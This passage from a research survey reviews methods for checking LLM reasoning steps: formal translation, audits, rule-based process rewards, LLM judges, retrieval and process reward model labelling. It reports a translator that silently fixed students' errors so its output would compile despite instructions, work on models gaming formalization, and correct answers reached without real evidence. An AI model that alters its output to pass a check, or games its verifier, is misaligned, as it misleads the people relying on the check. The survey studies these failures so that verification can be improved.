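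An experiment on the tax problems separated the two parts of the score. When Llama-3.1-8B had to satisfy only the check on premises, its accuracy rose by 11 points, but the share of unverified steps also rose, from 39% to 49%. Keeping to the given facts evidently didn't make the model's inferences easier to verify.

### What goes wrong between prose and logic

The translator can repair a mistake before it reaches the checker. *LeanSide* (2026) describes this problem in a tool that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In a typical case, a student left out a transpose and so multiplied matrices whose dimensions didn't match. Lean would not compile the faulty formula, so the system revised it until it compiled, even though it had been instructed to preserve mistakes. Prose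 has no matrix dimensions to trigger this exact repair, but a translator could still use background knowledge to change the year of Mary Shelley's death from 1822 to 1851 without flagging the correction.

A formula that compiles may not be a faithful translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests for this with 303 logic problems. In some experiments, the model tries to prove a statement true in one run and false in another. If both proofs succeed, at least one translation has changed the problem. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses Lean to prove or refute translations of single mathematical steps. If Lean refutes the translation of a valid step, the translation must be wrong. A translation can pass both tests and still change the meaning, for example by replacing a sentence with a different true statement.

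Premises that the writer left out cause more trouble in prose. Feng and colleagues ran their checker on chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without premises supplied by a language model:

| Test set | Chains that pass without added premises | Chains that pass with them | Right answers among passing chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
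| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Almost no reasoning chains pass unless a language model fills the gaps. Even then, 85% of the tax-law chains fail, and passing is a poor indicator of whether a biomedical answer is right. The pass rates look much lower than those in *LogicTrack* partly because a chain passes here only if every step does. If 67.5% of steps pass and failures are independent, 14% of five-step chains pass.

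Adding premises can also make a bad argument pass the check. In the second Shelley chain, a translator might add that Mary Shelley died before 1889. The premise is true, so a judge would accept it, and the conclusion would follow from a fact that the chain never used. Hu and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model to use explanations for synonyms and definitions, and never to fill logical gaps. Under this rule, some sound arguments will fail only because they leave out something obvious.

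Vague terms force the translator to make a decision that belongs to a lawyer or doctor. In the legal example from the previous section, Marla has moved to Denver with no definite plans to leave. To write this as a formula, the translator must decide whether "intends to stay indefinitely" is true or false, and all the legal difficulty lies in that decision. Once the translator picks "true", the solver derives with complete certainty that she is domiciled in Colorado. *LeanSide* reports a similar effect in mathematics, where translation sometimes turned students' vague steps into stronger claims than they had intended.

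Many legal conclusions also hold only by default. In Feng and colleagues' example, a child qualifies for a benefit if he is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie meets both conditions, so he qualifies. If another section excludes married children and Charlie turns out to be married, a lawyer would withdraw the conclusion. In standard logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so the two rules contradict each other in Charlie's case. The translator could add "and is not married" to the first rule, but then the solver can't conclude that a child qualifies until someone states that he is unmarried. Some formal languages, such as answer set programming, handle defaults better, but the translator still has to find every exception.

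Clinical reasoning adds the problem of probability, as in the false exclusions from the previous section. A translator might well turn "this disease causes fever" into "everyone with this disease has a fever". The solver would then confirm that a patient without a fever doesn't have the disease, a mistake that a doctor would object to. A more careful formula could include the probability of fever, but someone would have to estimate it well and decide how unlikely a disease must be before a doctor can rule it out.

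### Auditing reasoning without running it

Some checks need no translation into logic. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, train a model to write its reasoning in a format that looks like Python code. Each step has a name, inputs and outputs, but the inputs and outputs can be any text and no computer has to be able to run the step. In this format the Shelley chain might look like this:

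```
find_death_year("Mary Shelley") -> 1822
find_opening_year("Eiffel Tower") -> 1889
compare_years(1822, 1889) -> "died before it opened"
```

An audit is a small program that searches these records for suspicious patterns. One audit might require every input to a comparison to be the output of an earlier step. The chain above would pass, but the second Shelley chain would fail because it has no step that finds a year of death. Like the solver, the audit would not detect that 1822 is wrong.

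Leng and colleagues' main test is medical calculation, in which the model reads a patient's notes and computes a clinical score from rules or a formula in the prompt. In one example of a flawed chain, the model uses the wrong measurement for the first rule, skips the second and doesn't check the units for the third, but gets the right answer. An audit can catch the skipped rule by comparing the number of rules with the number of steps that evaluate a rule.

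Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples in this format and then by reinforcement learning (RL). On the rule-based calculations, 14% of its reasoning chains failed the audit for skipped rules. Of those chains, 21% had the right answer, compared with 47% of the chains that passed. About 20% of chains failed a check on whether the model had added up the rule scores correctly, and their accuracy was lower by a similar amount. Most of the chains that passed these audits still had wrong answers, so the audits find some procedural errors but can't establish that a chain is correct.

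In the formula-based calculations, by contrast, half of the chains failed a check for exact arithmetic, but their answers were right as often as those of the other chains, about 84% of the time. The benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so the errors were probably mostly rounding.

Someone has to write these audits for each task. Leng and colleagues also tried an automatic alternative, the "typicality audit", which uses only the order of the step names. A statistical model learns which sequences are common, without data on which answers are right, and flags the unusual ones. On the formula tasks, the most typical third of chains had 97% accuracy and the least typical third had 72%. But with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule tasks, the more typical chains were slightly, though not significantly, less accurate. Typical reasoning can be wrong, especially on tasks the model often fails.

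The semi-structured format caused little loss of accuracy. The semi-structured model scored 43% on rule-based calculations, compared with 38% for a model trained in the same way on ordinary reasoning, and the two were about equal on a set of medical and health benchmarks.

### Turning a written guideline into a reward

Experts in some fields have already divided the reasoning into small questions with fixed answers. For example, reviewers who combine clinical trials in a systematic review judge each trial's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or conduct have distorted its results. Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews, publishes detailed guidance on how to make this judgement.

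Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, program this guidance into a reward for RL. They call the method Verifiable Process Reward Models, although the reward comes from fixed rules, whereas a PRM is normally a trained model. For bias in how a trial assigned patients to groups, the model must answer four questions, and these rules then give the risk:

1. If the trial report doesn't describe the randomisation, the risk is moderate.
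2. Otherwise, if the method was not truly random, the risk is high.
3. Otherwise, if someone could have predicted the next assignment, the risk is moderate.
4. Otherwise, if the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise, the risk is low.

The model writes some free text for each question and then picks one of the allowed answers. The program ignores the free text. It compares the name and answer of each step with reference values and adds a reward for the final risk label:

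$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( w_t^{\text{name}} s_t^{\text{name}} + w_t^{\text{answer}} s_t^{\text{answer}} \right) + r_{\text{label}}.$$

Each $s$ is a score between 0 and 1 for a match with the reference, and each $w$ is a weight. If a model calls the assignments predictable but still gives the correct label, "low", it loses the reward for the wrong step, although it would get full marks under an answer-only reward.

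Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same RL algorithm, GRPO, once with each kind of reward. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each risk label and averages the results across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Test set | Answer-only reward | Answer and step rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 70.2 | 76.7 | 6.5 |
| RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | 58.0 | 58.5 | 0.5 |
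| RoBBR, other reviews | 45.1 | 47.2 | 2.1 |

The gain is large only on CochraneForest, and the training data came partly from the same collection. The gain is modest on the reviews from outside Cochrane, which better indicate performance on new material. Pronesti and colleagues give no error bars, so a half-point difference could easily be noise. With a second RL algorithm, the gains were more even, between 1.7 and 3.5 points, which makes some real benefit more likely.

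Most of the improvement still came from the answer reward. On CochraneForest, the untrained model scored 31.6, and training on step rewards alone raised this only to 35.3. Combining the answer reward with a reward for naming the right steps in the right order gave 71.8, and also rewarding correct step answers gave the full 76.7. Replacing the rule-based step rewards with scores from an LLM judge gave 56.1, well below the score from training on answers alone.

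"Verifiable" here means that a deterministic program checks whether the trained model's answers agree with reference answers, without using the trial report. The reference answers for the steps came from another language model, Llama 3.1 405B. Pronesti and colleagues showed it the expert's final risk label and asked for steps that justify it. STaR's rationalisation uses the same backward reasoning and has the same danger. Two master's students checked 20 of the resulting chains and found 96.7% of the step labels correct, which is encouraging but a small sample for a training set of more than 3,000 examples.

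### Where models break the rules

The benchmark *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well ten models without this training follow such rules in risk-of-bias assessments. The main part uses a newer version of the Cochrane guidance, with 22 small questions in five areas of bias. Fixed rules turn the answers into a risk for each area, and the overall risk is normally that of the worst area.

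The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the instructions for skipping irrelevant questions 98.9% of the time. Its risk label for an area matched the one the rules implied from its own answers 87.6% of the time, and it almost always combined the areas correctly. Yet only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish. Most of this drop comes from inconsistencies adding up across areas, since if each of five areas is independently consistent 87.6% of the time, all five will be consistent only 52% of the time. The model's labels matched its answers least often, 58% of the time, for deviations from the intended treatment, an area with a complicated set of rules.

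These scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model could misread every trial and still get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared the risk labels with those of experts. They obtained the labels both by asking the model directly and by having a program derive them from the model's answers to the small questions. Using the program instead of asking directly raised accuracy from 35% to 58% for Qwen3 32B and from 46% to 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 3 points, reaching 71%, and GPT 5.1 stayed at 55%.

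Since a program applies the rules without mistakes, the remaining errors must come from the answers to the small questions, or from cases where the experts departed from the rules. Newer models will probably answer those questions better, but the rules can't be used to check their answers. Deciding whether a trial report describes a truly random method still takes reading and judgement.

Huang and colleagues also report a "blind guess rate", which measures how often a model gives the right label without citing the right evidence, and it reaches 48% for one model. The rate depends heavily on how closely the cited text must match the expert's quotation. For Gemini 3 Flash, it is about 3% under the loosest threshold and 47% under the strictest. A model that cites a different but equally good sentence would count as guessing, so the high figures are weak evidence of guessing. Their count of right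 labels that conflict with the model's own answers is also hard to use, because for several models it implies that direct labels were more accurate than the program's, while the accuracy figures show the reverse.

### Which fields have suitable rules?

To copy the risk-of-bias method, a field needs an agreed list of questions with a small set of possible answers, a rule that turns those answers into a conclusion, and reference answers for many past cases. Pronesti and colleagues tested the method only on risk of bias, and warn that tasks without well-defined intermediate steps may not benefit from it.

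Clinical scores are probably the best candidates for checking by code. The stroke-risk score from the previous section assigns points to each condition, so a program can check the total and whether the model considered every item. Parts of tax and benefits law also qualify, and so do the environmental penalties described earlier, where each case passes through a fixed series of decisions. In all of these, a program could check how the model combines its findings, but a person or another model would have to check the findings against the patient's notes or the case file.

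Differential diagnosis fits much less well because doctors weigh probabilities and revise them as new results arrive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed rules would need to change for such tasks. Negligence law lists elements to prove, but one of them is whether someone took reasonable care, which no table of answers can settle. Multi-hop questions such as the Shelley example usually have no written guideline. A program can compare the dates, but only after someone looks up when she died.

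## How can a language model check a step written in prose?

A language model can read a prose step directly, so nobody has to translate it into formulas first. The simplest method is to give an LLM judge the question and the whole reasoning chain, and ask whether the reasoning is correct. Researchers have since found better ways to ask. None of them needs a specially trained verifier, but most need many more calls to the model.

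### Judging the whole chain at once

Early results were poor. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to check reasoning chains for arithmetic, date and letter-puzzle problems, half of them sound and half with a mistake. The model accepted 97% of the sound chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, so its accuracy was close to chance. Even on the date questions, which are the closest to ordinary prose and where it did best, it missed 74% of the flawed chains.

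Ling, Fang and colleagues suspected that most of a chain is irrelevant to any one step and distracts the judge. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, add that the text models learn from contains less checking than writing. If both are right, a judge should do better with a smaller and more familiar task.

### Showing the judge only the premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues had the writing model number every statement and cite the earlier statements that each step uses. They call this format Natural Programs. The second Shelley chain would look roughly like this:

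1. The question is whether the author of *Frankenstein* was alive when the Eiffel Tower opened.
2. (by 1) Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.
3. (by 2) She was English.
4. (by 1) The Eiffel Tower is in France.
5. (by 3, 4) So she was not alive when it opened.

To check statement 5, the judge reads only statements 3, 4 and 5 and decides whether statement 5 follows from the other two. Hiding the rest of the chain makes the gap in the reasoning easy to notice. The judge gives three verdicts on each step, and the majority verdict decides whether the step passes. A chain passes only if every step passes.

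With this method, GPT-3.5 accepted 85% of sound reasoning and caught 54% of flawed reasoning, for an average of 69%. Some of the improvement over the whole-chain judge comes from the new format and from checking one step at a time. When the judge checked single steps but saw all the earlier statements, it averaged 57%. Hiding the irrelevant statements mainly reduced false alarms, from 34% to 15%, while the share of flawed reasoning the judge caught rose only from 48% to 54%. Without a worked example of a check in the prompt, the average fell from 69% to 53%.

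The only premise that "She died in 1822" in the first chain could cite is that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, which gives no information about her death. A strict judge would therefore reject any date, including the correct one, 1851. Ling, Fang and colleagues allow common knowledge that the premises leave out, such as the number of days in November, so the verdict depends on whether the judge recalls the correct date. If it doesn't, more votes are unlikely to help. On one set of arithmetic problems, one vote caught 38% of the flawed reasoning and ten votes caught 40%.

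The writer has to use the special format, which is inconvenient for filtering existing chains. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) removes this requirement by having a model find each step's premises after the chain is written. The best models found at least about 90% of the premises. The judge then checks each step against its premises, and a program follows the links to mark every later step that depends on a faulty one.

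All the tests were in mathematics. On school problems, GPT-4o classified 80% of steps correctly when it saw only the premises of each step, compared with 69% when it saw the whole solution so far. Much of the gain came from steps that were valid in themselves but built on an earlier mistake. In solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 45% of these steps with this method, up from 13%. For steps that contained a mistake of their own, the figure rose only from 48% to 55%. So the gain comes much more from the program that follows the links between steps than from better judgements by GPT-4o.

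Showing the checker only the premises increased false alarms, the opposite of the Natural Programs result. On competition problems that the writer had solved correctly, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92% when it saw only the premises. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 91% to 51%. A small model used this way would discard a lot of good training data.

The method also suits algebra better than much professional prose, because a line of algebra usually follows from one or two earlier lines. In the letter puzzles, where every step depends on all the previous ones, Natural Programs caught only 6% of the flawed reasoning. A differential diagnosis, which draws on a patient's whole history, may be more like the letter puzzles. *Graph of Verification* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It still checks premises before conclusions, but it lets the user group several steps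 into a block where the text doesn't divide cleanly.

### When an earlier step is only probably right

A judge is often unsure about a premise. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, carry this uncertainty forward with a method called ARES. It starts from a set of given facts, which it assumes are true. For each step $s_k$ it draws $N$ random sets of premises, $P_1, \dots, P_N$. An earlier step enters a set with the probability that the judge found it supported. The score of the new step is the average verdict:

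$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{E}(P_i, s_k),$$

where $\mathcal{E}(P_i, s_k)$ is the judge's probability that the step follows from the set.

Suppose the given facts include the opening of the tower but not Mary Shelley's death, and the judge puts the probability that they support "She died in 1822" at 20%. That step then enters about a fifth of the sets. The conclusion follows only in those sets, so it scores about 0.2. A judge that assumes all earlier steps are true would give it nearly 1, following the first section's rule that a logical step is judged as if its premises were true. ARES instead estimates whether the chain has established the conclusion.

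ARES had its largest advantage on artificial logic problems that You and colleagues built to contain long runs of inherited errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it had a macro-F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for a judge that read the whole chain. On cooking recipes with missing ingredients or actions, which are a little closer to everyday prose, the scores were 0.63 and 0.53. The two methods tied at 0.64 on PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions. On another benchmark with very long chains, ARES did far better than the whole-chain judge, but a simple judge that saw all the previous steps did almost as well as ARES. You and colleagues' explanation is that errors spread less in naturally occurring chains, or that annotators didn't always mark them.

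### Working the step out again

SelfCheck gives the judge a task closer to writing. For each step, the model makes four separate calls:

1. It states what the step is trying to do.
2. It picks out the earlier steps and parts of the question that the step relies on.
3. It does the task again from that material, without seeing the original step.
4. It compares the two versions, and reports whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or isn't directly related.

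For the step "She died in 1822", the task is to state when the author of *Frankenstein* died, and the relevant material is that Mary Shelley wrote it. If the model now writes 1851, comparing the two dates reveals the error. But if it consistently confuses Mary Shelley with Percy Shelley, it will write 1822 again and the step will pass.

The method would probably miss the flaw in the second Shelley chain, whose last step decides whether she was alive when the tower opened. Even if the model receives only the facts that she was English and that the tower is in France, it may well recall her dates and conclude, correctly, that she was dead. The new version then supports the original, even though the original conclusion didn't follow from those facts. This is less of a danger in mathematics, where a model usually can't recall the answer to an intermediate calculation.

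Miao and colleagues combine the verdicts into a confidence score for the chain. If $c$ steps meet a contradiction and $u$ steps get the verdict "not directly related", the score is

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,c + 0.3u}}.$$

A chain with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and one result of "unrelated" lowers it to 0.85. The penalties are mild because the checks are often wrong.

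On 100 mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 told right solutions from wrong ones 66.7% of the time with SelfCheck, compared with 55.0% when it checked the whole solution at once. Much of the gain again came from picking out the relevant material. When GPT-3.5 gathered that material and then just looked for errors, it reached 63.1%, or 64.2% with a worked example, so rewriting the step added only about three points on this small sample.

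*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a simpler version of this idea on whole answers. The judge answers the question itself first and uses its own answer as the reference. It catches many more wrong answers from other models when its own answer is right, but marks down correct ones when its own answer is wrong. A judge that confuses the Shelleys would therefore accept 1822 and reject a chain with the correct date.

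### Errors that the writer and the judge share

Using a different model as the judge can help. In Miao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gained nothing from checking its own solutions to school mathematics problems, but gained about one percentage point when the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them. They think this is because different models make less similar mistakes. On competition problems, GPT-4 checked its own work better than GPT-3.5 did, presumably because GPT-3.5 couldn't follow the mathematics.

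A model judging another model's work can accept an error because it is lenient in general or because it holds the same false belief. A stricter prompt may fix leniency, but a shared false belief calls for a different model or an outside source. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two causes for medical questions about images. Each of six models judges the wrong answers of all six without being told which model wrote them. The analysis then compares how readily each model accepts its own errors and those of the others, after adjusting for how lenient each judge is and how persuasive each model's errors are.

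Errors from stronger writers are also harder for a judge to detect. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models judged answers from 15 models. Judges could spot weaker writers' errors because those writers often contradicted themselves, but when stronger writers were wrong, they made an early mistake and then reasoned from it consistently. The first Shelley chain also builds consistently on an early mistake. Developers usually choose a strong model as the teacher for synthetic data, so checking mainly for contradictions will probably miss many of the errors in that data.

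### One judge for each kind of fault

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) proposes checking whether a step is relevant, whether its arithmetic is right, and whether it agrees with the earlier steps. For arithmetic, the model extracts any calculation and a program runs it. For each of the other two checks, the model judges the step several times, and the share of favourable answers becomes the step's score. A fourth score measures how probable the step's wording is under the model. The chain's score is the geometric mean of the step scores, so one doubtful step lowers it but does not determine it alone. If three steps score 1 and the fourth scores 0.5, the chain scores 0.84.

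The relevance judge should flag "She was English". The coherence judge would accept every step in both Shelley chains, because it checks only for contradictions, and neither the false date nor the unsupported conclusion contradicts anything before it. The arithmetic check applies only if the chain includes an explicit calculation such as 1889 − 1822 = 67.

The experiment used Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023, to write 40 chains per question and then choose the best one. On CommonsenseQA, the set of everyday questions that STaR used, selecting by all the scores gave 57% accuracy, compared with 49% when selecting by the most probable wording alone. On StrategyQA, another set of commonsense questions, using all the scores gave 57%, compared with 61% for wording alone. These figures measure final-answer accuracy, not how often the judges assessed a step correctly.

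Later prompts cover more kinds of error. *Enhancing Self-Correction in Large Language Models through Multi-Perspective Reflection* (2026) uses one prompt that tells the model to look for leaps in logic, unsupported assertions and circular reasoning as well as contradictions. A model given this prompt should flag the conclusion of the second Shelley chain. Another prompt tells the model to look for what the reasoning has overlooked.

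*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted contradictions, invented facts and omissions in reasoning chains, and found that omissions were the hardest to detect for people and for every model tested. Unlike the other errors, an omission isn't in the text, so a reader can notice it only by knowing what should be there. Checking premises helps when a missing step leaves a conclusion unsupported, but not when a doctor's note gives adequate reasons for one diagnosis and never mentions a second that deserved a test.

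Some steps are true, relevant and consistent with everything else but contain almost no reasoning, such as "To answer this, we should compare the author's lifetime with the date of the opening." One such sentence does no harm, but a chain of them gives no reason for its answer. *FaithRL* (2026) uses a judge that passes a step only if it "contains meaningful reasoning" and the evidence supports it. The drawback is that this rule also requires the judge to reject harmless planning sentences and to decide what counts as meaningful.

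### Looking up the facts

A judge model may recall that Mary Shelley died in 1851, but if it doesn't, only an outside source can correct it. Usually, a model first rewrites the step as a claim that makes sense on its own, such as "Mary Shelley died in 1822". A search engine then looks for documents about the claim, and a model compares the claim with their contents.

The rewriting can change the verdict. A search for "Shelley died in 1822" could easily return a biography of Percy Shelley, which confirms the date, and the judge would then pass a false step about Mary Shelley.

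*SAFE* (2026) applies this kind of check while a model answers questions that need facts from several passages. After each step, the verifier decides whether the passages support it. If they don't, the verifier explains what is wrong and suggests a correction, and the model revises the step before continuing. In the Shelley chain, the model would correct the date before using it in the conclusion, if one of the passages covers her death.

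*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) breaks the question, the documents and the reasoning into short subject-relation-object statements and compares them. The step "She died in 1822" conflicts with the evidence if a document gives the year as 1851, and is merely unsupported if no document mentions her death. The system can also report that evidence for part of the question is missing, or that the search found the evidence but the model never used it. A filter for training data should treat these cases differently, because a conflict is good reason to reject a step, but an unsupported step may still be true.

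Documents rarely help check the inference itself, since few biographies mention whether their subject lived to see the Eiffel Tower. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) therefore combines several of the methods described so far. A model divides the chain into steps and links each one to its premises, a search checks the factual steps, and the solver Z3 checks the logic of the others. The translation problems from the previous section remain, but the search can catch a false date that the solver alone could not detect.

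Retrieval also depends on the quality of the source and on how carefully the model reads it. In *CO-FACTCHECKER*, Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a model that, while checking a claim about gun laws, used as evidence an inauthentic source that professional fact-checkers had cited only as an example of where the claim was spreading. The model also treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns. A judge that compared its steps with the retrieved text might have found them well supported. Sahnan and colleagues therefore involve an expert. An editing program turns the expert's comments into changes to particular steps, and the model continues from the corrected chain.

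### Keeping the steps that recur

If a model writes several chains for the same question, its accidental errors should differ between chains, while correct steps should recur. Majority voting applies this idea to final answers. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2025) extends it to steps by asking a model which step in one chain, if any, is equivalent to a given step in another.

Ling, Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 study of correct answers with wrong steps appeared in the second section, use recurring steps to write a new chain. Their method, CRAFT, works as follows:

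1. The model writes five chains.
2. A program removes steps whose vocabulary is unusual compared with the rest.
3. A model turns each chain into a graph, with steps as points and logical relations as links.
4. A program merges the five graphs and drops the links with little support.
5. The model writes a new chain, one step at a time, in the order that the merged graph gives.

Comparing vocabulary won't catch the false date, because "She died in 1822" and "She died in 1851" differ in only one word, but comparing the links between steps can. A link's weight in each chain is 70% model confidence and 30% word overlap between the two steps. The program adds up the link's weights across the five chains, divides by five and keeps the link if the result is at least 0.3. The steps "She died in 1822" and "So she was not alive when it opened" share one word out of eleven, so even with full confidence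 their link has a weight of about 0.73. The result is 0.29 if two chains contain the link and 0.44 if three do, so for this step the method amounts to a majority vote.

This works well against guessing. The model from the second section that picked a year of death at random would usually answer "no", so majority voting on answers would show strong agreement. But its chains would rarely agree on the year, so CRAFT would discard all the invented dates. Agreement can also restore a step that one chain left out. But if most chains confuse the two Shelleys, CRAFT will keep 1822 and discard the occasional correct 1851. Ling, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify a shared error, and say that using more chains reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

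CRAFT gave the most accurate answers in seven of eight comparisons with other methods on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Agreement between chains seems to explain only a small part of this, since accuracy fell by an average of just 2.4 points when CRAFT used one chain instead of five. On one set of logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 61% with ordinary reasoning, 85% with CRAFT on one chain and 87% with CRAFT on five. Most of the benefit must come from reorganising and rewriting the steps, or from an extra pass that the method sometimes adds for particular subjects. The logic puzzles supply all their facts, so the results are little evidence of how well agreement removes false beliefs about law or medicine.

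### Does it help to show the judge the right answer?

In a test by Ling, Liu and colleagues, knowing the answer made little difference to how well models found faulty steps. The test used 200 PRMBench items for each of three kinds of fault: redundant steps, invalid steps, and steps that go wrong because of a missed condition or a trick. Across all the faults together, knowing the answer changed no model's accuracy on steps by more than about two percentage points. As the second section reported, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which became very slightly better at finding redundant steps. GPT-5.4-nano's score on the same task fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but the drop was not significant.

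There is little reason to expect a larger benefit in prose than on these mathematical items. Knowing that the answer is "no" doesn't help a judge find the error in the first Shelley chain, because the chain also reaches "no". It could even make the judge more likely to accept the faulty step. Two approaches to filtering training data, CaSE and SWiRL, judge a step using only the text before it.

### What the checks cost

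The number of model calls rises quickly when a judge checks steps individually. The figures below assume a chain of ten steps and exclude the calls needed to write it, except for CRAFT, which has to write its own.

| Method | Model calls | For ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole chain | 1 | 1 |
| Check against passages already supplied | 1 per step | 10, plus rewrites |
| CRAFT with five chains | 10, plus 1 per step of the new chain | 20 |
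| Separate judges for relevance and coherence | 2 per step, each repeated several times | 20 per repeat |
| Natural Programs with three votes | 3 per step | 30 |
| Premises found afterwards | 3 per step | 30 |
| SelfCheck | 4 per step | 40 |
| ARES | 17 to 265 samples per step | 170 to 2,650 before reuse |

ARES needs fewer calls in practice than in theory because many of its random sets of premises are identical, so it can reuse the verdict. Reusing verdicts cut the number of calls to between 3% and 31% of the theoretical figure in You and colleagues' tests. The looser setting, with 17 samples per step, did nearly as well as the strictest one on the artificial problems and recipes, but somewhat worse on mathematics.

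Calls differ in length, so the table is only a rough guide to how much compute each check uses. A Natural Programs check reads a few sentences, while SelfCheck rereads most of the chain in two of its four calls per step. A check against evidence also needs a search whenever the passages don't come with the question. For the medical training set in the second section, with two ten-step chains for each of about 10,000 questions, SelfCheck would take around 800,000 calls. A developer could avoid most of them by running a lighter check first and using SelfCheck only on doubtful steps, but the lighter check is likely to pass confident, coherent errors like the wrong Shelley's date of death.

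## Where do the labels for training a step verifier come from?

The LLM judges in the previous section need no special training, but most of those methods make several calls for each step. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on examples of right and wrong steps and can usually score a whole chain in one pass, but the examples are hard to get. Many labelling methods start from something already taken as correct, such as the final answer, a written solution or an expert's judgement, and prose tasks often offer less of this than mathematics does. Others rely on a logic engine or a model's own judgement.

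### From step labels to a chain score

Most PRMs are language models that give, at the end of each step, a probability that the step is right. If $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $p_i$ is the PRM's probability, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

where $k$ is the first wrong step, or the last step if none is wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, discard everything after the first error, because those labels could confuse the model. From the first Shelley chain, a PRM would therefore learn that "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" is right and "She died in 1822" is wrong, and would never see the other two steps.

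To compare chains, a developer has to turn the step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM doubts the date in the Shelley chain but is confident about the rest, and is mildly unsure about every step of another chain:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelley chain with the false date | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
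| Other chain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The average ranks the chain with the false date higher, because its three high-scoring steps offset the low-scoring one. The minimum gives the other chain a clearly higher score. The product also ranks the other chain higher, but only slightly, and it penalises length, so ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60.

Developers use the chain score in two main ways. In best-of-N, they sample N chains for a question and keep the one with the highest score. In weighted majority voting, they add up the scores of the chains that give each answer and choose the answer with the largest total. Most tests of PRMs report how often these procedures pick the right answer, which is only indirect evidence that the PRM can recognise a wrong step.

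### Human labels

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. Its labels, about 800,000 in total, cover only 12,000 mathematics problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM*. The estimated accuracy of the labels is around 80%.

Human labelling requires only that a reader can recognise a correct step. In law and medicine that reader has to be an expert, which is expensive, and people agree less about prose, as the REVEAL annotators in the first section showed. Most later work has therefore looked for ways to get labels with fewer people.

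### Rollouts, and why they fail in prose

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 project by Wang and colleagues, replaced the annotators with the reference answer. To label step $s_i$, a model continues the chain from that step $N$ times. The step's score is the fraction of these continuations, called rollouts, that reach the reference answer $a^*$:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{i,j} = a^*],$$

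where $a_{i,j}$ is the answer of the $j$-th continuation and the bracket counts 1 if the two match. This is the same success rate that the first section used to define a step's usefulness, so rollouts measure usefulness and treat it as correctness. They need a reference answer, and they also need wrong steps to lead to wrong answers.

The false step "She died in 1822" scores close to 1 because nearly every continuation will compare 1822 with 1889 and correctly answer "no". Of the 79 false years that the guessing model in the second section could pick, 70 lead to "no" and would get a high score, and only the other nine would get a low one. The unsupported conclusion in the second Shelley chain also scores 1, because by that point the chain already contains the right answer.

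Guessing makes the labels even less informative. Zhang and colleagues found that rollout labelling worked best when a step counted as right if any of eight continuations reached the correct answer. That rule is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. But if the continuations are guesses, at least one of the eight will be right 83% of the time on a five-option question and 99.6% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so few steps would be labelled wrong.

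Rollout labels are noisy even in mathematics, because a model can still reach the right answer after a wrong step, or fail to solve a hard problem after a sound step. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions. For each solution, the PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score balances the PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones.

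| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
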